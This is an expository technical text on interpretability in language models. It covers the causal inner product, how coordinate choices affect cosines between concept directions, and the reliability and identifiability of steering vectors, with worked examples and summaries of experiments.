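At the last layer, we can use word pairs such as "king" and "queen" to find a concept's direction among the token vectors, but steering requires its direction among the context vectors. Park and colleagues found a way to calculate the context direction from the token direction. Their method depends on how we choose to measure angles, which also determines what the cosine between two steering vectors means.

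### Measuring a concept and changing it

Write γ_W for the token direction of a concept W and λ_W for its context direction. If W has a token direction, the two token vectors of every word pair for W differ by a positive multiple of γ_W. Call the multiple α for "king" and "queen". The softmax formula then gives the measurement theorem:

log [P("queen" | x) / P("king" | x)] = α λ(x)·γ_W.

So the token direction is a reading direction for context vectors. The multiple may differ between "roi" and "reine", but the direction is the same.

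By the intervention theorem, steering a model by adding a positive multiple of λ_W, the context direction for male⇒female, raises the log-odds of "queen" against "king" and leaves those of "roi" against "king" unchanged. This follows from comparing two contexts that are a counterfactual pair for male⇒female. The log-odds of "reine" against "queen" are the same after both contexts, so by the measurement theorem, the difference between the two context vectors has a zero dot product with the English⇒French token direction. The same holds for every concept that is causally separable from male⇒female, meaning that the two concepts can take any combination of values.

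This guarantee covers only comparisons between words that differ in a single concept. For example, a model might give "king" and "reine" a probability of 0.45 each, and "queen" and "roi" 0.05 each. Adding enough of λ_W to multiply the odds of female against male by 9 in both languages leaves the odds of "reine" against "queen" at 9 to 1, as the theorem guarantees. But "reine" then has most of the probability, and the total share of French words rises from 50 to 82 percent.

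### How coordinates change a cosine

Multiplying every context vector by an invertible matrix M and every token difference by (M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves all predictions unchanged, by the theorem on equivalent models. In the two-concept model, suppose M subtracts the second coordinate of each context vector from the first. Then (M⁻¹)ᵀ adds the first coordinate of each reading direction to the second.

| Quantity | Original coordinates | New coordinates |
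|---|---|---|
| Context vector for sentiment 2 and language 1 | (2.5, 1) | (1.5, 1) |
| Reading direction for sentiment | (1, −0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Sentiment reading | 2 | 2 |
| Reading direction for language | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| Language reading | 1 | 1 |
| Concept direction for sentiment | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Concept direction for language | (0.5, 1) | (−0.5, 1) |
| Cosine between the concept directions | 0.45 | −0.45 |

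The readings also agree for every other text, but the cosine has changed sign. If M instead added 9.5 times the second coordinate to the first, the cosine would be 0.995. M can be chosen to give any cosine strictly between −1 and 1.

Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, since training returns one particular set of weights. But they argue that researchers must show that the angles are stable across training runs before drawing more general conclusions from them. Nelson and colleagues' comparison of two Pythia-160M runs gives some reason to expect such stability.

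The problem is worse inside an attention head. A head weights earlier tokens using dot products between vectors called queries and keys. In a standard head, multiplying all the queries by any invertible matrix and all the keys by its inverse transpose doesn't change what the model computes. The cosine between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, as Yao and colleagues point out.

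### The causal inner product

An inner product on token differences has the form ⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀKw, where K is a symmetric positive definite matrix. The ordinary inner product uses the identity matrix for K. Park and colleagues propose choosing K so that causally separable concepts are at right angles:

γ_WᵀKγ_Z = 0 whenever W and Z are causally separable.

This causal inner product converts token directions into context directions. The vector Kγ_W has a positive dot product with γ_W and a zero dot product with the token direction of every separable concept, and so does the context direction λ_W. If γ_W and the token directions of the separable concepts form a basis of the space, only one direction has both properties, so Kγ_W must be a multiple of λ_W.

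Finding K from the concepts themselves would take thousands of accurately estimated directions. Park and colleagues instead use the whole vocabulary. They assume that if one picks a token at random, with every token equally likely, its dot products with λ_W and λ_Z are uncorrelated for separable W and Z. Learning that a random word is French, for example, should tell us little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

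K = Cov(γ)⁻¹ and λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the token vectors.

A four-word vocabulary for the two-concept model shows the formula at work. Build each token vector from the reading directions r₁ and r₂, adding r₁ for positive words and subtracting it for negative ones, and treating r₂ the same way for French and English:

| Word | Token vector |
|---|---|
| good | r₁ − r₂ = (1, −1.5) |
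| bon | r₁ + r₂ = (1, 0.5) |
| bad | −r₁ − r₂ = (−1, −0.5) |
| mauvais | −r₁ + r₂ = (−1, 1.5) |

Their covariance matrix has the rows (1, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.25), and its inverse has the rows (1.25, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Multiplying r₁ = (1, −0.5) by the inverse gives (1, 0), which is a₁, and multiplying r₂ = (0, 1) by it gives (0.5, 1), which is a₂. The formula converts both reading directions into concept directions without using any pairs of contexts.

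The formula works because sentiment and language are uncorrelated in this vocabulary. Suppose instead that 40 percent of the tokens are like "bon", 40 percent are like "bad", and 10 percent are like each of the other two. The formula then turns r₁ into a multiple of a₁ − 0.6a₂, and steering with that direction lowers language by 0.6 units for every unit it raises sentiment.

The proof also requires as many mutually separable concepts as there are dimensions, which is 4,096 for Llama 2 7B. If a model has more mutually separable concepts than dimensions, no causal inner product exists, because a 4,096-dimensional space can contain at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions. Even when the assumptions hold, they leave one positive number per dimension undetermined. Park and colleagues set all these numbers to 1 and acknowledge that they have no principle for choosing them. The choice affects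 only the length of λ_W for concepts in the basis, but it can change angles that involve other concepts.

### What a cosine between steering vectors can mean

At the last layer, whether steering one concept will disturb another depends on the dot product of the first concept's context direction with the second concept's reading direction. An ordinary cosine does not predict this interference. In the original coordinates, the directions for sentiment and language have a cosine of 0.45, yet adding the sentiment direction a₁ does not change language. With the map that produces a cosine of 0.995, the two vectors point in almost the same direction but still change different concepts.

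The causal inner product does give the angle between two steering vectors a meaning that doesn't depend on coordinates. Adding v to the context vector changes the score of each token y by v·γ(y), and adding w changes it by w·γ(y). The correlation between the two lists of changes, taken over the whole vocabulary, is

vᵀCw / √(vᵀCv · wᵀCw), where C = Cov(γ).

With the covariance formula, this value equals the causal cosine between the corresponding token directions. It is the same in all equivalent models because v and w change the log-odds by the same amounts in each. A value of 0.45 means that tokens favored by v also tend to be favored by w. For a₁ and a₂ in the four-word vocabulary, the value is 0.

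Most steering vectors come from middle layers, which have no token vectors of their own, so the formula doesn't apply there. The cosine between two of these steering vectors measures the angle between them in one model's coordinates at one layer. It may still be useful for comparing vectors within that model, but it doesn't by itself establish that two concepts are independent or related. It also can't be compared directly with a cosine from another layer, where the coordinates may stretch different directions.

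### The experiments on Llama 2

In 2023, Park and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 7B, using their 27 sets of word pairs. They averaged the token differences in each set to estimate its token direction, then calculated the causal inner product between every two concepts. Most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal. The exceptions were pairs of related concepts, with the ten sets about verbs forming one block and the four language pairs another.

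Directions for language pairs that share a language should overlap somewhat. If each language had its own vector, all perpendicular and of equal length, English⇒French and French⇒German would have a cosine of −0.5, because French is the end of one change and the start of the other. English⇒French and German⇒Spanish would have a cosine of 0. The causal inner product roughly reproduced this contrast, while the ordinary inner product showed little overlap between English⇒French and any of the other language pairs.

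Most separable concepts in Llama 2 were also nearly orthogonal under the ordinary inner product, which surprised the researchers. The clearest exception was the direction for frequent⇒infrequent word pairs (such as "bad" and "terrible"), which overlapped with many unrelated concepts. In Google's Gemma 2B, the ordinary inner product did not reflect meaning, but the causal one still did. The ordinary inner product may therefore have worked in Llama 2 only because of a lucky feature of that model.

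A test of the measurement theorem used 218 French and 214 Spanish contexts from Wikipedia. The French⇒Spanish token direction separated the two groups, and the male⇒female direction did not. This is good evidence for the theorem, because the French⇒Spanish direction came from isolated words and the contexts were ordinary text.

For steering, they multiplied the male⇒female token direction by Cov(γ)⁻¹ and added the result to the context vectors of 15 prompts that call for the word "king". The log-odds of "queen" against "king" rose, while those of "King" against "king" stayed about the same. However, the softmax formula makes these shifts identical for every prompt, so the 15 prompts amount to a single test of the log-odds. The most likely next word does depend on the prompt:

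| Prompt | Strength 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long live the | king | Queen | queen | queen | queen |
| The prince matured and eventually became the | king | king | em | queen | queen |
| In a monarchy, the ruler is usually a | king | king | her | woman | woman |

("Em" is the first token of words such as "emperor".) The vector clearly favors female words, but not always the female counterpart of "king", and "a her" is ungrammatical.

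Park and colleagues also checked their assumption about random tokens and found that the tokens' dot products with λ_W and λ_Z were uncorrelated for separable concepts. This check adds nothing to the test of orthogonality, because when λ_W = Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W, the covariance between the two dot products is γ_WᵀCov(γ)⁻¹γ_Z, which is the causal inner product of γ_W and γ_Z.

### Eight languages in three newer models

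Marinov and colleagues applied the same method to three other concepts and 28 language contrasts, which cover every pair of eight languages (four Germanic and four Romance), in Qwen3-4B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Llama-3-8B. Of the 378 pairs of language contrasts, 210 involve four different languages. If the language vectors were perpendicular, the cosine for each of those 210 pairs would be 0, and most of the measured cosines were close to 0.

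They concede that high-dimensional vectors can look orthogonal after this kind of adjustment regardless of what they represent, so they rely on the overlap between similar languages. For example, if Spanish and Portuguese have similar vectors, English⇒Spanish and German⇒Portuguese should overlap even though they share no language. Some of the overlap may come from spelling, since contrasts involving German overlapped with capitalization, as they had in Llama 2.

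The overlap also appeared in ordinary text. The Italian⇒Portuguese direction partly separated French from Spanish Wikipedia passages, but the German⇒English direction did not. Marinov and colleagues suggest that a safety filter built in English might likewise carry over better to some languages than to others, but they did not test any filters.

Steering worked less well than measurement. Adding the calculated context directions shifted the log-odds of the target words as expected but gave only limited control over generated text. Steering was also very sensitive to context and to how words split into tokens. All eight languages are Indo-European and use the Latin alphabet, so the results may not extend to less similar languages.

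### Objections to the covariance formula

Using the causal inner product is equivalent to whitening the token vectors (rescaling them so that they vary equally in every direction) and then taking the ordinary inner product. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) objects that whitening makes almost everything orthogonal. If a model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could make all the token vectors perpendicular, and any invented categories would then appear separable. Real models have far more tokens than dimensions, but even random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions.

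In experiments with the code from Park and colleagues' later work on concept hierarchies, five nonsense categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", showed the same geometry as animals. An untrained matrix of token vectors also showed this geometry. Words for joy were orthogonal to sadness, although one would expect opposites to point in opposite directions.

The nonsense and untrained cases show that near-orthogonality is weak evidence that a model has learned to separate two concepts. The joy and sadness case is less damaging to the theory, under which separable concepts must be orthogonal but orthogonal concepts need not be separable. It does show that the causal cosine can miss a relationship that matters to people. A reader commenting on Golechha and colleagues' post questioned whether these experiments could have turned out differently. The axes of each plot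 were averages of the same words it displayed, so even nonsense words would appear in the expected place. The same criticism applies to the original animal plots.

A better control is to scramble the concepts and check whether the pattern of cosines disappears. In a presentation of their work on hierarchies, Park and colleagues compared the cosines from Gemma 2B with those from shuffled vectors and with distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings. The blocks of verbs and languages in Llama 2 are also harder to attribute to whitening than the zeros are, because whitening random vectors would not group concepts by meaning.

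*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) reports that a sparse autoencoder found no coherent features in token vectors that hadn't been whitened. This supports whitening the vectors before training, but the benefit might come from evening out the variances and be unrelated to causal separability.

Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper*, tried to distinguish these explanations. They mapped concept directions from one language to another using the rotation that best aligned the two languages' representations, with or without whitening first. As a control, they whitened with a fake covariance matrix that had the true variances but assigned them to random directions. Over 17 models and four language pairs, true whitening beat plain rotation in 50.3 percent of comparisons, and fake whitening beat it in 51.0 percent. So the particular directions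 in the covariance matrix made no detectable difference. But neither version helped, possibly because they added 0.1 to every variance. If most variances are much smaller than that, whitening barely changes the vectors.

Another finding by Acharya and colleagues fits the covariance formula better. In the four models where they examined differences between tokens, those differences lay mainly in directions where token vectors vary a lot. Differences between activations leaned towards directions where token vectors vary little, and in 13 of the 17 models they leaned that way more than random directions did. The formula predicts a shift of this kind, because multiplying by Cov(γ)⁻¹ divides each component of a token direction by the variance in that direction. This support is only indirect, because Acharya and colleagues didn't test the formula's prediction for individual concepts.

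The formula also counts every token in the vocabulary equally, including tokens that could never come next in a given context. Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that the natural geometry for these representations is information geometry, which measures a change in a vector by how much it changes the model's probabilities. For softmax, this means weighting each token by its current probability when calculating the covariance, so the angle between two steering vectors depends on the context. They use this geometry to steer with linear probes and prove that their method changes the target concept while changing other concepts as little as possible.

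## What successful steering shows about a direction

Researchers usually test a contrastive steering vector by adding it to a model's activations and checking whether the output changes as intended. If it does, the vector affects the behavior, but it may not be the concept's direction, because many other vectors could pass the same test.

For a given model, layer and set of text pairs, there is exactly one average difference vector, but many vectors can have the same measured effect on the outputs. In the two-concept model, suppose a test measures only the sentiment of the output, and adding v raises it by r₁·v. The concept direction a₁ = (1, 0) raises sentiment by one unit, and so does every vector (1 + 0.5t, t), for any number t. With t = 1, this is the confounded vector (1.5, 1), which also raises language by one unit. If the test also requires language to stay fixed, only t = 0 passes.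 In a 1,600-dimensional space, a single score gives only one equation for the vector's 1,600 unknown components.

### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that even a model's complete output can't determine a steering vector. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the token scores by approximately Jv, where J is the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the sensitivity of every token's score to every coordinate of the activation. If Jv₀ is zero for some vector v₀, then J(v + v₀) = Jv, so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output. Such vectors v₀ form the null space of J. If the null space contains a nonzero vector, infinitely many steering vectors are equivalent to v.

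The last condition need not hold. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 dimensions, J can have rank 4,000, in which case its null space contains only zero. Venkatesh and Kurapath expect the rank to be much lower because a model's output distributions occupy few dimensions, but they did not estimate the null space. At the last layer, the diversity condition rules out a null space with nonzero vectors. If two vectors have the same effect on all log-odds, their difference has a zero dot product with every token difference. Since the token differences span the space, the two vectors must be equal (ignoring the model's final rescaling of the activation).

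In earlier layers, J also changes with the text, so v₀ would have to lie in J's null space for every text. Venkatesh and Kurapath correctly point out that more prompts don't help if all of them share a null space, but their illustration assumes a shared null space.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured sensitivity directly from the Jacobian in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In a typical context, the effective number of sensitive directions was 23 to 47, depending on the model, or about 1 percent of the dimensions. So most directions have little effect on the output in any one context.

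But the effective number of sensitive directions can be small even when many more directions have some effect. It is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where each λ is the squared sensitivity along one direction. If ten directions have λ = 1 and a thousand have λ = 0.01, the effective number is about 40, yet all 1,010 directions have some effect, and the thousand weak ones account for half of Σλ. Shafran and Geva also found that the sensitive directions vary between contexts, so a component that has almost no effect in one text may matter in another.

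### The orthogonal-perturbation test

To test their claim, Venkatesh and Kurapath computed a steering vector v for each of three traits (formality, politeness and humor), using 50 pairs of prompts per trait. One such pair might request a formal and an informal message on the same topic. They then added a random vector v⊥, perpendicular to v, and compared the text generated with v and with the perturbed vector on 100 new prompts. They used a word-based formula to score each text from 0 to 1 for the trait.

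Cohen's d is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and researchers commonly treat values below 0.2 as negligible. The table gives the results for ten random perturbations. The last column compares steering with v⊥ alone to steering with v.

| Model | Trait | Cohen's d | Correlation of scores | v⊥ alone, relative to v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Formality | 0.075 | 0.285 | 100.4% |
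| Qwen2.5-3B | Politeness | 0.092 | 0.414 | 100.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Humor | 0.072 | 0.044 | 100.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Formality | 0.096 | 0.192 | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Politeness | 0.085 | 0.347 | 100.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Humor | 0.119 | 0.016 | 95.9% |

If random vectors score as high as v, then v probably had almost no effect. To a first approximation, v⊥ and −v⊥ have opposite effects, and a random draw is equally likely to produce either, so random vectors should have no effect on average. The last column suggests this explanation, which is simpler than Venkatesh and Kurapath's conclusion that the perturbed vectors are equivalent to v.

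Unsteered scores would settle this, but the paper gives none for politeness or humor. A graph for formality includes a steering strength of zero. The paper also describes differences of up to 0.022 in Qwen as less than 2.5 percent, which implies scores of about 0.9 and leaves little room for steering to raise them.

The perturbation may also have been too small to matter. Venkatesh and Kurapath write that they chose its size so that the perturbed vector was about as long as v. Adding a perpendicular component always lengthens a vector, so unless they rescaled the result, the component must have been small relative to v. An appendix gives the component's length as 1 but doesn't give the length of v. If v had a length of 10, the perturbation would turn it by less than 6 degrees.

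Even if a large perturbation had left the scores unchanged, the outputs could still have differed. By the paper's estimate, only 20 to 25 percent of a random perturbation's squared length lies in the null space. The rest should change the token scores, though perhaps in ways that a count of polite words misses. Venkatesh and Kurapath also expected a high correlation between the scores under the two vectors but did not find one, although random sampling of the text could explain that.

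As the two-concept model illustrates, many vectors are consistent with the same few behavioral scores. For middle layers, it is still unknown whether many vectors would also be consistent with the complete outputs over all texts.

### Different vectors, same circuits

Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) give better evidence in *What Drives Representation Steering?* that very different vectors can produce the same behavior. They obtained refusal vectors for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B in three ways. The first vector was the difference between mean activations for harmful and harmless instructions. They trained the second to make the desired responses more likely, and the third to favor the desired response over a contrasting one. At the same layer, the cosine similarity between any two of these vectors was only 0.10 to 0.42.

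Cheng and colleagues then looked for each vector's circuit, the connections between model components that carry its effect to the output. They estimated the importance of every connection, kept the most important ones, and reset the others to their unsteered values. Keeping about 10 percent of the connections recovered 85 percent of the mean-difference vector's effect. The circuits for the three vectors overlapped by about 90 percent or more, and each vector still worked when restricted to another vector's circuit. Random circuits twice as large recovered less than 10 percent of the effect.

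Vectors with such low cosines may act so similarly because they share a component that affects steering and differ in components that hardly affect it. For example, two vectors of length one that share a component of length 0.5 and are otherwise perpendicular have a cosine of 0.25. Results from Cheng and colleagues support this explanation. They could set about 85 percent of a vector's entries to zero in Gemma, and 96 percent in Llama, and still keep most of the steering effect. The remaining entries overlapped between methods more than expected by chance.

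The shared circuits don't establish that all three vectors represent the same concept. Any vector that makes a model refuse must raise the scores of words like "cannot", so the later layers may use the same connections for all such vectors. One could test this with vectors that cause refusal for an unrelated reason, such as an ambiguous question. Cheng and colleagues studied only refusal of harmful requests and acknowledge that their findings may be specific to it.

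### Which claims steering supports

In *Position*, Joshi and colleagues use Pearl's three levels of causal knowledge to match claims about a model to the evidence for them. Their example is also refusal:

| Evidence | Claim it supports | Claim it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation: activations at a layer predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | This layer produces the refusal |
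| Intervention: changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the model's refusal mechanism, or the change will work against new attacks |
| Counterfactual: for one harmful request that the model answered, a certain change would have made it refuse | The change would have worked for this request | The change would work for other requests |

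A probe's accuracy is evidence of the first kind, and successful steering is evidence of the second. Joshi and colleagues call a steering vector a control handle. To conclude that the model represents honesty along a vector that controls it, one must also show that the vector stands for a variable the model uses. The vector may instead combine several concepts or rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use.

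They suggest three further kinds of evidence: the vector should work on other distributions of text, have specific effects, and combine predictably with other interventions. In the two-concept model, adding a₁ and a₂ together changes each concept by one unit. If the sentiment vector is (1.5, 1) instead, adding both vectors changes language by two units, which reveals the confound.

Interpretability papers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supports. They judged the claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which they acknowledge some authors may use only by convention.

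A researcher can easily check what a language model would have written with a vector added to its activations by rerunning the same prompt with the same random numbers. It is much harder to find out what the model would have written if only its representation of honesty had changed, because the researcher must first know which change to the activations does that. Successful steering can't show that a vector changes only one concept, since both a₁ and the confounded vector (1.5, 1) raise sentiment.

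### Variation between inputs

A vector can also work on average and fail on many inputs. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024) found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* that the effect of steering varied widely between inputs, and that spurious biases contributed substantially to this variation for some concepts. According to the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), one such bias was a preference for particular answer tokens, such as A over B, which persisted even with balanced training data. Steering success also depended more on the dataset than on the model.

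If a steering vector also favors one answer letter, it can make the desired answer less likely on some questions. Suppose a vector raises the log-odds of the desired answer by 0.5 through the concept, but also raises the log-odds of A over B by 1. The total effect on the desired answer is +1.5 when that answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. In a test where A and B are each the desired answer equally often, the average effect is still +0.5, even though the vector makes the desired answer less likely on half the questions.

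In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how common such reversals are. They used the method of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2 7B Chat, with 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about an AI assistant's behavior and personality. For about one third of the test questions, steering made the desired answer less likely relative to the other one. The share ranged from 3 percent in the best dataset to 50 percent in the worst.

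Steering had larger average effects and fewer reversals on datasets whose difference vectors pointed in similar directions. The same was true of datasets whose positive and negative activations overlapped less along the steering vector. Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when the model doesn't represent the behavior along a coherent direction.

Part of the link between agreement and effect size may be arithmetic. When difference vectors point in different directions, their average is shorter. If they all have length one and an average pairwise cosine of 0.25, their average has a length of about 0.5. Braun and colleagues mostly added these averages without rescaling them, so datasets with less agreement also received weaker steering. The difference in length can't easily explain the reversals, because shortening a vector doesn't normally change the sign of its effect.

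Agreement among the difference vectors also doesn't show that their average is the concept's direction. If every pair raises both sentiment and language by one unit, the difference vectors agree perfectly, but their average includes the language direction as well as the sentiment direction a₁. If language rises by one unit in half the pairs and falls by one unit in the other half, the difference vectors have cosines of only 0.83 and 0.45 with their average, but the average is exactly a₁. High agreement therefore predicts a consistent effect, but that effect may include unintended changes, such as a change in language.

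Reversals can also come from the context. Shafran and Geva measure a concept by the total probability p of the next words that express it. For a small intervention, they show that the change in p is a product of three factors:

- Capacity is how much the intervention changes the token scores, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities.
- Responsiveness is √(p(1 − p)), which is small when the concept's words are either very unlikely or almost certain.
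- Alignment is the correlation between the changes in score and whether a token expresses the concept.

Responsiveness matters even when a vector always has the same effect on the log-odds. Suppose it always raises the log-odds of the concept's words by 1:

| Probability before steering | Probability after steering | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| 0.50 | 0.731 | 0.231 |
| 0.99 | 0.996 | 0.006 |

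Shafran and Geva tested the three factors on 50 concepts and 16,000 passages of web text. When the other factors were high, low capacity reduced the effect of a mean-difference vector by 84 percent, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95 percent. Low alignment could make the vector suppress its own concept. An average over many inputs can therefore include texts where the vector works, has almost no effect, or suppresses the concept.

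They also calculated the direction that would most effectively promote each concept in each context. In most of the models, the directions for the same concept in two contexts had a cosine below 0.2. The linear representation hypothesis concerns how activations change between the texts of a clean pair, so these low cosines don't contradict it. The most effective direction for making certain words more likely also depends on which other words are likely, so it can vary between contexts even at the last layer, where adding a fixed vector changes the log-odds by the same amount in every context.

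The same measurements help explain why probes often steer poorly. Mean-difference vectors had 26 percent more capacity than probe vectors. When Shafran and Geva restricted probes to the sensitive directions, median steering scores improved by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model. The probes' accuracy at detecting concepts fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent. The restricted probes often steered about as well as mean-difference vectors. This is consistent with the distinction between reading directions and concept directions, although low capacity is a separate reason a vector can steer badly.

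### Checking a vector extracted from pairs

Before running more elaborate checks, a researcher should compare the steered outputs with unsteered outputs and with outputs steered by random vectors of the same length. Without these comparisons, they can't tell whether there is a steering effect to explain. It also helps to report the share of inputs for which steering moves the output the wrong way, since an average can hide these cases.

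**Split-half agreement.** Let c be the cosine between the vectors from two random halves of the pairs. If the sampling errors are independent and spread over many dimensions, the cosine between the vector from all the pairs and the vector that unlimited pairs would give is about

√(2c/(1 + c)).

A split-half cosine of 0.5 corresponds to about 0.82 for the full set, and a split-half cosine of 0.8 corresponds to about 0.94. If the value is low, collecting more pairs should help. Near-duplicates, such as two questions from the same template, should go into the same half. Otherwise the halves share errors, which inflates the cosine between them.

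High agreement between vectors from different samples doesn't rule out bias from confounded pairs. Braun and colleagues drew 200 to 500 examples at a time and found that, for each kind of prompt, the resulting vectors had cosines above 0.99 with one another. But when they wrote the same examples as different kinds of prompt, with instructions or worked examples added, the cosines between the vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Some of the difference arises because they recorded the activations before the answer token for some prompts and at the answer token for others, but even among prompts that already contained the answer, the cosines went as low as 0.25.

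**Pairs that vary a suspected nuisance.** If language may have risen along with sentiment, a researcher can write a second set of pairs in which sentiment rises by the same amount and language falls. For example, if the original vector is (1.3, 0.6) and the new one is (0.7, −0.6), half their difference is (0.3, 0.6), or 0.6a₂, so language contributed to the original vector. Their average is (1, 0), which is free of language. If language had affected neither vector, the two would differ only by sampling error.

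The average is clean only if the two language shifts are equally large. If language falls by one unit in the new pairs, the new vector is (0.5, −1) and the average is (0.9, −0.2), which overcorrects. Pairs that hold language fixed avoid the problem, but it isn't always possible to write them. Measuring the cosine between the original vector and a language vector can't replace such pairs, because the clean directions a₁ and a₂ already have a cosine of 0.45.

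The outputs need a similar test, using cases where the target and the nuisance call for different answers. The entailment problems of Yuan and Vlachos are an example. Such a test can only detect nuisances that someone has thought of.

One test of a direction is whether a steering vector computed from one kind of text, such as restaurant reviews, also works on another, such as political news. Tan and colleagues found that steering vectors often generalize well, but that for several concepts they failed after reasonable changes to the prompt. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* adds that the vectors generalized best when the model already showed the target behavior without steering. This could be because steering has difficulty promoting words that the context makes very unlikely.

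A vector can fail to transfer to a new domain for more than one reason. Computing a second vector from pairs in the new domain and applying it there helps narrow down the cause. If the second vector works where the first one failed, the two domains gave different directions, either because the original pairs also differed in a nuisance feature specific to their domain or because the model represents the concept differently in the two domains. If neither vector works, the new context may offer few ways to express the concept.

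Successful transfer to a new domain rules out a nuisance that occurs only in the original domain, but not one that accompanies the concept in both. In the transfer test of the sparse shift autoencoder's French vector, for example, tokenization could accompany French in both domains. The new domain should therefore be one where the suspected nuisance doesn't accompany the concept. If positive restaurant reviews tend to be short, a suitable test of a sentiment vector would use texts in which the positive ones are long.
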